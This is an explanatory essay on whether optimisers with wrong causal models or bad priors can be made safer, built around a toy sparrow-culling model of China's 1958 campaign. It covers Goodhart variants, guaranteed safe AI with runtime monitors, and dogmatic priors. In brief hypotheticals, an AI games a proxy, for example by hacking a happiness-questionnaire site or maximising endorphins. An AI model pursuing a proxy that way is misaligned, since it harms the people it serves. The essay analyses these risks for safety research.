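# Whether wrong causal models and bad priors can be mitigated without first finding the correct model of the world

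## Causal models, priors and how an optimiser can get them wrong

An optimiser is any agent or procedure that chooses the action its model predicts will score best. Examples include a chess program and a ministry that sets farm policy by forecasting harvests. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the basic idea as arg max f(a), meaning the action a to which the function f gives the highest score. For the ministry, f is a forecast based on beliefs about what causes what. If one of those beliefs is false, the action with the best forecast can do serious harm even though everyone involved expects it to do good.

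People disagree about whether anything can make such an optimiser safer before it has the right causal beliefs. Some hold that every safeguard relies on estimates from the same wrong model and so inherits its mistakes. Others think evidence will correct the model, or that someone can test and repair it piece by piece, or that an agent can act safely while its model stays wrong. Much of the explicit argument comes from writers on AI safety, who draw on tools from statistics, economics and philosophy. The usual example is from Chinese farm policy.

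### Sparrows, insects and grain

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows do eat grain, but they also feed their young on insects that destroy crops. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, used county records to estimate the campaign's effects. People killed about two billion sparrows in two years. Rice yields fell a further 5.3%, and wheat yields a further 8.7%, for each standard deviation increase in how well a county's habitat suited sparrows. The economists attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and nearly two million deaths, to the campaign. The biologist Zhu Xi had warned against it, pointing out that when Frederick the Great tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, pests broke out and he had to import new birds.

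A toy version with invented numbers makes the mistake easy to follow. Let S be the number of sparrow flocks (now 20), I the quantity of insects and G the tonnes of grain. The truth is:

I = 10 + b(20 − S), with b = 1

G = 100 − S − 2I

Each flock of sparrows eats a tonne of grain, each unit of insects destroys two tonnes, and each flock that disappears adds b units of insects. With 20 flocks there are 10 units of insects, and the harvest is 60 tonnes. The agent in charge tries to maximise the harvest. Its model is correct except that it sets b = 0, so it assumes sparrows have no effect on insects.

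| Action | Agent's prediction | Actual harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all 20 flocks | 60 | 60 |
| Cull two flocks | 62 | 58 |
| Kill every sparrow | 80 | 40 |

So the agent kills every sparrow. Removing one flock saves the tonne it would have eaten but loses 2b tonnes to insects, a net change of 1 − 2b tonnes. This is a gain of one tonne if b = 0, a loss of one tonne if b = 1, and zero if b = 1/2. When b = 1, omitting the link between sparrows and insects therefore reverses the advice. As long as the flocks stay at 20, as in the first row of the table, the term b(20 − S) is zero whatever b is, so the agent could forecast harvests perfectly for years without any sign that its model was wrong.

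The usual measure of such a mistake is regret. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines it as the expected score of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent follows. If the agent can only remove flocks or leave them, its best policy scores 60 tonnes. Killing every sparrow has a regret of 20 tonnes, and the small cull has a regret of 2 tonnes.

### Causal graphs, and seeing against setting

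A causal model is a graph of what directly causes what, with the strength of each link. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause, called a parent, to its effect. The true grain graph has three arrows: S → I, S → G and I → G. Insects are a mediator in it, a variable on the causal path from the action to the outcome. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. If we add a variable for the number of larvae that sparrows eat, S → I becomes a path through that variable. The arrows may not form a loop. If plentiful insects also led to more sparrows, the modeller would give each year its own nodes, with an arrow from this year's insects to next year's sparrows. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, describe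 this as the standard way to handle feedback.

Most of a causal model's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) emphasises that a missing arrow means the model assumes zero influence, whereas an arrow only allows for an influence whose strength remains to be estimated. The agent with b = 0 has assumed that value rather than measured it, because its model has no arrow from sparrows to insects and therefore no coefficient to estimate.

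The graph also shortens the arithmetic of probability. The chain rule turns any joint distribution into a product of conditional ones, for instance

P(S, I, G) = P(S) · P(I | S) · P(G | S, I),

and a causal graph allows each variable to depend on its parents alone. In general, P(v₁, …, vₙ) is the product of the terms P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ). This is the factorisation of the joint distribution. The true grain graph keeps all three factors as they stand. In the agent's graph insects have no parents, and the middle factor shrinks from P(I | S) to P(I).

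Now the agent acts. An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of waiting to see what value it takes. To compute the result, delete the factor for the variable in question and put the chosen value everywhere else it appears. Killing every sparrow gives

P(I, G | do(S = 0)) = P(I | S = 0) · P(G | S = 0, I)

in the true model, where insects rise to 30. The agent has P(I) where the true model has P(I | S = 0), and P(I) leaves insects at 10. The recipe assumes that the remaining mechanisms go on working as before, a property that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list under the name modularity.

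In this example, seeing that S = 0 and setting S = 0 lead to the same forecast, because nothing else influences both sparrows and grain. The forecasts differ when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example. Let U be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let X and Y each copy U. If we see X = 1, then U = 1 and therefore Y = 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. Setting X = 1 cuts the link from U to X but doesn't change U, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p. If p = 0.3, an optimiser that used the first probability in place of the second would expect setting X = 1 to always give Y = 1, when it would do so only 30% of the time.

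Pearl generalises from cases like this that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. In his example, we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Different causal graphs can fit the same data equally well.

### How a causal model fails

A causal model can have the wrong arrows, the wrong strengths or the wrong noise. This division comes from Mateusz's essay *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

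The missing arrow between sparrows and insects is an error in the causal model's structure. Mateusz's medical example is Alzheimer's drug research that targeted amyloid plaques. If the plaques are only a symptom, clearing them may not help the patient.

Errors of strength are harder to rank. If the agent is given the arrow it lacked but believes b = 0.2, its graph is right, but it expects 0.6 tonnes more for each flock it removes. It therefore still kills every sparrow, forecasts 72 tonnes and gets 40. If it believes b = 0.6, it is also well off the truth, and its forecast for a full cull (56 tonnes) is 16 too high, yet it leaves the sparrows alone. This decision depends only on whether the estimate of b is above or below one half.

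Noise is whatever the listed causes leave unexplained, such as weather. If noise is simply added to the harvest that the other causes produce, misestimating it does not change which action has the highest expected yield, as Mateusz also points out. But the mistake can matter a good deal for other decisions, such as how much food to store. Suppose the village needs 50 tonnes to eat, and one year in ten a storm destroys 40. An agent that has the correct value of b but expects swings of only five tonnes will spare the sparrows, store nothing, and have only 20 tonnes in a storm year.

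Mateusz also asks when the error arose. The agent may never have learned the correct model. Frank and colleagues note that sparrows live mostly on grain and other farm produce in winter, while insects make up as much as 70 to 80% of a fledgling's diet in spring and summer, so an agent that studied sparrows only in winter would have accurate data but the wrong causal graph. Or the model may have been correct until the world changed, as when farmers stop spraying and the birds become the main check on insects, or until the agent acted on it.

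David Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* puts the removal of crop-eating birds in that last group, under the name causal Goodhart, where acting on a measure breaks the causal link that made it a guide to the goal. Mateusz replies that, strictly speaking, intervening on a variable cannot change a causal diagram, so the apparent break means that the diagram left something out. Both descriptions fit the grain example. "Insects stay at 10" was true every year until the cull and false afterwards, while I = 10 + (20 − S) was true throughout. Mateusz's description is more exact, but Manheim's is closer to what the agent experiences, since its model makes no wrong predictions until the cull.

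### A wrong model, a bad prior and a wrong goal

Agents are rarely certain of one model. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over several hypotheses. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives them before seeing the data, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior: P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

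Suppose the agent considers both b = 0 and b = 1, and gives b = 1 a prior probability p. It expects 80 − 40p tonnes from killing every sparrow and 60 from leaving them, so it kills them whenever p is below one half. A prior of p = 0.001 is bad because the agent considers the true value, b = 1, but nearly rules it out. Someone then removes a couple of flocks and surveys the insects, and each survey gives a result ten times as likely under b = 1 as under b = 0. The odds on b = 1 start at 1 to 999. Three independent surveys raise them to 1,000 to 999, just enough for the agent to leave the sparrows. If p were 0, no number of surveys would change the odds.

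An agent with p = 0 has a wrong model in the sense that its hypotheses do not include the true one. Economists and statisticians call this misspecification. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), which studies the long-run behaviour of such agents, applies the term when the set of distributions an agent considers does not include the true one. Under the definition in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a correctly specified agent must have a hypothesis that matches the truth for every action, including those it has never tried. The b = 0 model is therefore misspecified, even though it is exactly right about the harvest if nobody touches the sparrows.

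Realizability is the opposite assumption, that the prior gives the true process some probability. Many guarantees about learning depend on it. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what can go wrong without it: an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its estimates of simple averages may be arbitrarily bad, and its attempts to identify causal structure may fail. An agent with these problems may still predict its observations quite well.

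In practice, a bad prior can be hard to distinguish from a wrong model, because few people assign a prior of zero on purpose. Pearl points out that priors on ordinary statistical quantities matter less as the sample grows, while causal assumptions keep their influence at any sample size. If an agent only estimates the arrows already in its model, a missing arrow has the same effect as p = 0, whether or not anyone chose to leave it out.

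A wrong goal is a different fault from a wrong model. An official whose promotion depends on the number of dead sparrows would kill them all even with a perfect model of the insects. In a thought experiment, we can tell the two faults apart by giving the agent the true value of b. If it wants grain, it will stop killing sparrows. The evidence suggests that the Chinese government did want grain. Frank and colleagues found that the state raised its grain quotas in the counties that suited sparrows best, as planners would if they believed the campaign would increase the harvest there. This is indirect evidence of motive, but later events support it. In 1960, after scientists presented data on what sparrows eat, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. Killing the sparrows would have been the correct choice if b were 0, and VoxDev, a publication on development economics, calls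 the campaign's apparent logic "not irrational on its face".

### What would count as correct, and as mitigation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "correct". If it means a full description of the world, nobody will ever have a correct model. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed copy of it. MIRI allows a partial exception, in which an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but could work out their consequences only very roughly. On that reading of "correct", any possible mitigation must work without the correct model.

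A more modest standard is to have the right graph and strengths over a chosen set of variables, so that the model gives the right answer for every intervention on them. An even more modest standard is to get one effect right. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by what an analyst has to assume. In one common framework, the analyst assumes only that nothing hidden drives both a particular treatment and a particular outcome once certain background factors are held fixed, and can then work out that one effect. In another, the analyst assumes a full system of equations with independent errors and can work out every effect in the system.

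The grain example shows how much these standards differ. Substituting the equation for insects into the equation for grain gives G = 40 + S when b = 1. This model has one arrow and does not mention insects. It correctly predicts 60, 58 and 40 tonnes for the three actions in the table, so it is a correct model for decisions about sparrows. It cannot guide decisions about pesticide, because it does not predict what would happen if farmers sprayed the insects.

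To choose between killing the sparrows and sparing them, the agent only needs to know whether b is above one half. Mistakes near that threshold do little harm. If b is 0.6 and the agent believes it is 0.4, it kills every sparrow and loses 4 tonnes rather than 20. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that when the probabilities in a causal model are slightly wrong, an agent can still use the model to find a policy whose regret grows only in proportion to the errors. Their analysis covers only tasks in which the decision does not change the environment, so it does not apply to culling sparrows.

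"Mitigation" can also mean several things. It could mean reducing the expected harm, as when persuading the agent to cull 10 flocks instead of 20 cuts the loss from 20 tonnes to 10. It could mean putting a bound on the harm. A limit of two flocks a season keeps the first season's loss to 2 tonnes if b = 1, but would allow a loss of 18 tonnes if b = 5, so the bound depends on knowing something about b. Or it could mean eventually correcting the model. After a cull of two flocks the harvest is 62 − 4b, so if there is no noise, a harvest of 58 shows that b = 1.

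Eventual correction is a weak standard by itself. China met it, but only after nearly two million deaths. The government reversed its policy within about two years and reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, and rice and wheat yields gradually recovered. The limit of two flocks would have saved more grain without improving anyone's understanding of sparrows. It is an incremental fix, a change that corrects one error or limits one harm and leaves the rest of the model as it was, so an agent that obeys the limit still believes that b = 0.

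## The view that the correct model has to come first

In its strongest form, the view is that no addition to an optimiser will make it safer while its causal model is wrong. A penalty for side effects depends on a forecast of those side effects, and a margin of caution depends on an estimate of what could go wrong. The forecast and the estimate both come from the wrong model. On this view, someone therefore has to find the correct model first, and the optimiser should not act until then.

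The closest source for this view is David Manheim's 2018 essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, which is much more cautious. Manheim calls his conclusions provisional and says he is not very familiar with AI safety research. He concludes that strategies for minimising an agent's impact "do not seem likely to fix the problems of causal mistakes", which is weaker than saying that nothing can. He also makes an exception for oracles, AI systems that answer questions but never act.

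### The argument in steps

Manheim's essay still contains most of what the stronger claim needs. Its premises are:

1. An agent that acts has to rely on some causal model, however tentative.
2. Causal structure is hard to learn, and building a cleverer agent does not make it easy.
3. Acting can itself change the structure.
4. The harm may appear only long after the action.
5. The agent computes its caution and its impact penalties from the same faulty model.

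If all this is true, the argument goes, every patch inherits the fault.

It is hard to see how an agent could act without some kind of causal model. An agent that simply trusts correlations is treating them as causes, which is itself a causal model, and often a bad one. Manheim argues that causal structure is difficult to learn, citing the computing time and number of experiments required, as well as the record of public policy, where intelligent people have repeatedly campaigned for measures that turned out badly.

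He expects causal mistakes to show up when AI systems are in full use rather than in earlier tests, because test designers usually decide which actions are available and use their own causal knowledge to do so. In reply to a reader, he gives an example of late harm. Someone asks an AI for a glass of water, and the AI, knowing that water can be ordinary or heavy, serves the two in equal parts. The person falls ill only months later, so feedback after each glass would not catch the error. The example shows how supervision fails when harm is delayed, but it is not a clear case of a wrong causal model, since the AI may understand heavy water better than the person does and the fault may lie in the request.

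The grain example shows more directly how a penalty can share the fault of the model used to calculate it. Suppose the agent that believes b = 0 must forfeit a tonne of grain for every unit by which it expects to change the quantity of insects. It expects no change, and therefore no penalty, so it kills every sparrow. Insects then rise from 10 units to 30. A human supervisor who shared the agent's belief would have approved the plan. Manheim makes the same point about people who give feedback on an agent's projected outcomes.

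But suppose the agent must forfeit two tonnes for every flock it removes, a number it knows exactly. It expects to gain one tonne and lose two each time, so it leaves the sparrows alone, still believing that b = 0. A patch is affected by the model's error only if it relies on the part of the model that is wrong. The penalty's designer had to suspect that sparrows might matter, but didn't need to know why or how much. However, the penalty would also stop the cull if b really were 0 and killing the sparrows would bring in another 20 tonnes.

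The premises show that some patches will fail. To show that all of them will, the argument also needs the premise that every possible patch relies on the faulty part of the model, and Manheim does not defend that premise.

### Causal Goodhart

The claim that acting can change the structure comes from work on Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) examines how the relationship between a goal and a metric can collapse when a regulator acts on the metric to pursue the goal. Sometimes choosing options with high scores is enough to cause this. In regressional Goodhart, the top scorers owe part of their scores to error in their favour. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the metric. Causal Goodhart, by contrast, requires the regulator to intervene. For example, a company that uses a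 map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may put up so many in one place that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal Goodhart by what the regulator intervenes on.

The regulator may set a shared cause of the metric and the goal. In their example, students take two tests and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skill, which raises both scores. Suppose each score is the student's skill plus independent noise, and the skill and each noise term have a variance of one. The correlation between the tests is then 1/2. If the teacher drills every student to the same high level of skill, only the noise still varies, and the correlation falls to zero. Both sets of scores may well have improved, but the teacher can no longer use one test to predict who will do well on the other.

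The regulator may instead set an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. Suppose a district's harvest determines how much grain reaches its granary, and the granary's stock determines the figure in the ministry's report. An official who fills the granary with grain from elsewhere raises the figure without increasing the harvest.

Or the regulator may manipulate the metric itself. The official writes a higher number in the report, or a teacher changes the grades, but the harvest and the students' knowledge stay the same.

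Manheim's sparrow example doesn't fit neatly into any of these three forms. The closest is the shared cause, because the number of sparrows affects both the grain lost to birds, which the planners wanted to reduce, and the harvest. But removing sparrows also lowered the harvest, in addition to weakening a correlation, and the planners failed to foresee this because of an ordinary missing arrow in their causal model.

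Manheim and Garrabrant also give explanations of the effect that are hard to reconcile. In their joint paper, they say it can occur without uncertainty or any incorrect understanding of the relationships, but later they attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a "simple lack of foresight". In his own essay, Manheim says it is always a mistake of understanding. The windmill example suggests how this inconsistency arose. The company may know exactly how wind speed determines power and still forget that its own windmills affect the wind. Whether it has misunderstood anything depends on whether "understanding" includes the consequences of what it is about to do.

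Whether the trouble is lack of foresight or misunderstanding matters for the view that the correct model has to come first. If the agent lacks foresight, a correct model is not enough, because the agent also has to apply it to its own actions. A correct model would fix a misunderstanding, but other things might too.

The idea that ignoring causal structure is dangerous has some formal support. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a system that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account ends up with a metric that departs from the true goal. They treat three structures separately: an ordinary confounder, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade adapted from earlier work. But their result doesn't imply that only a full causal model can help.

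### Which mistakes the pessimism covers

Manheim thinks some errors of causal structure can be mitigated. For those that only make regressional or extremal Goodhart worse, he recommends the usual remedies: limiting how hard a system optimises, keeping the power to stop it, revising its metric as people learn more, and checking with an outside source before the system moves into unfamiliar territory. He is pessimistic about actions that change the causal structure.

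That boundary is hard to draw, because an action that seems to change the structure may simply have effects that the original diagram left out. The sparrow cull can be classified either way, and one of the usual remedies, a trial cull of two flocks, reveals the error with a loss of two tonnes.

But suppose the insects take three years to multiply. In the meantime, the harvest after the small cull is 62 tonnes, as forecast, and the agent takes this as a reason to kill more sparrows. A large part of Manheim's case therefore depends on the effects being delayed. When the effects of a small step show up quickly, it matters little whether we say the action changed the structure or exposed an error in the model.

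He made a further concession in the discussion below the essay, writing that an AI might avoid the problem by identifying the areas where it does not understand causation and "being extra careful there". The AI would need to know where its model is weak, but it would not need the correct model.

A reader went further and proposed an impact measure that would never need the true structure. The agent would predict the causal structure of the world with and without its action and try to keep the difference small, even if both predictions were wrong. Manheim was unsure how this could work, given how complex causal structure can be. It would fail in the grain example, because neither prediction would link sparrows to insects and the agent would find no difference to minimise. The same reader suggested that an AI should explain how its plan would cause a metric to rise. If the metric is a happiness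 questionnaire and the plan involves hacking the website that hosts it, a person can reject the plan without understanding the hack. Manheim replied that this works only where people understand the domain, and often they don't.

### Choosing instead of intervening

Garrabrant, who first proposed the four kinds of Goodhart effect, was more hopeful about the causal kind. He suggested choosing among existing options by their scores instead of forcing a score up. Someone who buys farmland by comparing past harvests does not need to know about insects, because the harvests already reflect the effects of any insects. When intervention is unavoidable, he suggested first using statistical methods to check that the proxy really causes the goal. Manheim quotes this second suggestion and objects that we cannot infer causal structure well enough, even with randomised trials.

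Writers on optimisation describe a similar contrast between selection and control. A selection process can examine an option without bringing it about, whereas a controller has to bring an option about to find out what it is like, and often cannot undo it. Engineers designing a rocket can simulate thousands of trajectories and discard the bad ones, but the guidance system gets only one attempt once the rocket is in flight. Causal mistakes are more dangerous for the guidance system because each error changes the situation it has to deal with next.

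The line between the two is not always clear. Enough test launches would leave debris in orbit that endangers later tests, so the sampling would change the conditions being sampled. An oracle only selects an answer, but if people act on its answers, the results may be as irreversible as if it had acted itself. Conversely, a government can make a policy more like selection by trying it in one county, as long as few sparrows and insects cross the boundary.

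Selecting for high scores on a wrong metric can still lead to error, though it does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a metric M that equals the goal G plus an error. They represent optimisation by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. In causal-graph terms, this is observing a high score rather than setting one.

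When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance, the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold m. If the goal has variance 2, the error has variance 1, and the two are independent, cases selected at a very high threshold have an expected goal of about two-thirds of m. The correlation between metric and goal within those cases falls towards zero, but the selection still works, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. The outcome is worse when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. In one such example, raising an already high threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal a hundredfold. The harm a flawed metric does therefore depends on how its errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal.

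### Mixing several metrics

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics might make optimisation more robust, and leave this for future work. Manheim had made a related proposal in 2019, in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, published the same year. The essay criticises the idea that an agent becomes safe to optimise once it spreads probability over several possible goals. Demski argues that averaging several slightly wrong goals gives another slightly wrong goal. He left out causal Goodhart, and Manheim discussed it in his comment.

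Manheim argued that choosing a metric at random, or mixing several, can reduce the harm from errors about causal structure when no other party is trying to game the result. This departs from the view that nothing helps until the causal model is right. The errors do harm because someone has picked a metric that correlates with the goal without causing it. If a substantial part of the mixture is causally connected to the goal, the agent can no longer score well while ignoring the goal. His example is an AI that equates human happiness with endorphins in the brain, and so fills the universe with drugged rats. If half the weight goes to a better measure of life satisfaction, which also involves a good deal of endorphins, a world that does well on both becomes more attractive to the AI. He conceded that mixing may not be enough to make up for a measure as bad as endorphins.

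Demski replied that a mixture does not necessarily push an agent to satisfy every hypothesis in it. Suppose an AI assigns a 50% probability to the goal of making paperclips and 50% to making staples. An object that served as both might be larger and less efficient than either. The AI would then do better to gamble on whichever takes fewer resources to make and ignore the other.

We can see Demski's point in the grain example. Let the agent's score give weight w to the tonnes of grain saved from sparrows and weight 1 − w to avoiding losses to insects, and suppose it knows that b = 1. Each flock it removes changes the score by

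w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2.

This is negative when w is below two-thirds and positive when w is above it. An agent using the mixture therefore kills no sparrows when w is 0.6 and all of them when w is 0.7, and there is no weight at which it prefers to kill half.

The example also shows a limit that Demski's reply does not address. An agent that believes b = 0 expects the cull to have no effect on insects, so it will kill every sparrow for any w above zero. Mixing metrics helps only if the second metric brings in information from outside the model, which here means that someone measures the insects and the agent learns from the measurements.

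### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned a version of the view that the model comes first into a research programme. The programme aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, which require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model, ideally by producing a proof that others can audit.

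They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%. The comparison supports building good models before relying on them, although engineers reduced the collapse rate with theories that were only approximately true.

Because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The weakest option is to have no explicit model and leave the assumptions implicit in the training data. A black-box simulator is slightly better. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The strongest option also uses no world model, because the specification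 would hold in every possible world.

This does not require a complete model, but the model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and allow for its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, so even a very good model gives weak assurance over a long period. The value of ε also has to be established separately from the proof.

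Critics think this only moves the problem. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued that a developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified parts of its landing software but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

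A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had argued against a more ambitious proposal than the real one, because nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. A longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, bases its argument on the difference between an exact model and a sound one. A sound model can be vague as long as the truth lies within the range it gives. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true without giving the temperature. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs and switches to a more conservative controller if they disagree.

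Suppose the grain agent's specification requires a harvest of at least 50 tonnes, and the model allows any value of b between 0 and 2. In the worst case, each flock removed lowers the harvest by three tonnes, so the verifier can approve a cull of up to three flocks. This is safe for the true value, b = 1, even though nobody knows that value. Suppose instead that the model allows only values between 0 and 0.4. Under this model every cull raises the harvest, so the verifier approves killing all the sparrows, and the harvest falls to 40 tonnes. The proof is valid in both cases, but the second model is unsound because it excludes the true value of b. Guaranteed safe AI therefore needs much less than the correct model, but it does need a model that doesn't rule out the truth.

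Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about complexity by arguing that every approach to safety depends on some beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. If no sufficiently accurate model is possible, they add, then presumably no other method can ensure safety either. This last step is doubtful, because a cap on the size of a cull, or a cage around a machine, can prevent harm across a wide range of causal models, most of which the person who installs it may be unable to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that such a cap is a specification that holds in many possible worlds, which their own ranking allows for.

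The British research agency ARIA funds work on these ideas under a programme called Safeguarded AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, and general AI systems would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Making proofs easier to produce does not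 answer the critics' question about whether the model fits the world.

### Where the other views disagree

People who reject the argument for putting the model first reject different parts of it. Those who rely on evidence to correct a bad prior deny that causal structure is too hard to learn. They expect observation to lead the agent to the truth as long as it gives the truth some probability. Those who would test and repair a model piece by piece deny that a fault in one part spoils everything the agent computes from the rest. Those who want an agent to choose safely among several possible models deny that it must act on a single one. Those who would limit or supervise the optimiser deny that its caution has to come from its own model, since someone else can set a limit of two flocks. All four approaches have to deal with harm that appears late, because neither the agent nor its supervisors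 have a reason to stop while the agent sees nothing wrong.

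## The view that evidence corrects a bad prior

An agent with bad beliefs can end up with good ones if it keeps checking them against what happens. In Bayesian statistics, if the prior gives the true hypothesis some probability, however small, and the rival hypotheses make different predictions about the data the agent collects, the posterior will concentrate on the true hypothesis. The agent doesn't have to find the correct model first, as long as that model is among the hypotheses it considers.

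### How fast evidence works

Suppose that in the grain example, weather makes each harvest vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. Each season someone removes two flocks in a fresh district that has 20. The expected harvest is 62 tonnes if b = 0 and 58 if b = 1. It is easiest to follow the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of b = 1 divided by the probability of b = 0. If the noise is normally distributed and b is really 1, each trial raises the log-odds by an average of

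(62 − 58)² / (2 × 4²) = 0.5.

A prior of 1% for b = 1 means log-odds of −4.6, so the agent needs about ten trials to reach even odds, at which point it stops wanting to kill the sparrows. With a prior of one in a million, it needs about 28. A prior 10,000 times smaller therefore takes only about three times as many trials to correct, though no number of trials can correct a prior of zero.

These figures are averages, and variation in the weather can obscure the evidence. After ten trials, an agent that started at 1% still has about a 45% chance of preferring the cull. Each trial also loses two tonnes of grain, so ten trials lose as much as killing every sparrow once. The agent can correct a large mistake quickly, but only after making it. If it kills every sparrow, the two forecasts differ by 40 tonnes, and a single harvest is much stronger evidence, adding an average of 50 to the log-odds.

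David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, describes two agents who see the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of the whole future converge. The measure of disagreement is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two agents give to any one event. One agent's probabilities can be the true ones. A prior that gives the true process positive probability cannot rule out anything that process allows, so an agent with that prior makes forecasts that approach the true probabilities.

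QuantEcon simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart, and the total variation distance between their beliefs has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. If each agent had been certain of a different rate, the distance would have stayed at 1 forever. Parmigiani (2012) writes in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that agents must be "not too opinionated" for their beliefs to converge.

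The theorem is about forecasts of what the agents will observe. Two ministries that both give b = 1 a probability of zero will agree perfectly. An agent that never removes a sparrow will keep forecasting harvests correctly without learning anything about b.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent can also avoid the evidence that would correct its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In any computable world, AIXI's prior includes the truth, and AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. But it does not generally learn to predict the results of actions it never tries, so it may not learn to act as well as possible, as some researchers had hoped it would.

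Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and π can be any computable policy, however foolish. They take an ordinary universal prior ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from π. The dogmatic prior is a mixture of ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small.

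While the agent follows π, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 to ε however long the agent runs. If the agent departs from π, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It will therefore follow π as long as the expected reward from π exceeds ε. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof by giving every environment a much more heavily weighted twin that differs only in punishing departures from π.

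Suppose a village kills every sparrow each year by custom and harvests 40 tonnes. The agent who decides whether to continue the cull is 99% sure that skipping it even once would end all harvests forever. If that is wrong, skipping it would bring 60 tonnes. The expected harvest from skipping is therefore 0.6 tonnes, so the agent continues the cull. Both hypotheses predict 40 tonnes from a cull, so after a thousand harvests of 40 tonnes the agent is still 99% sure.

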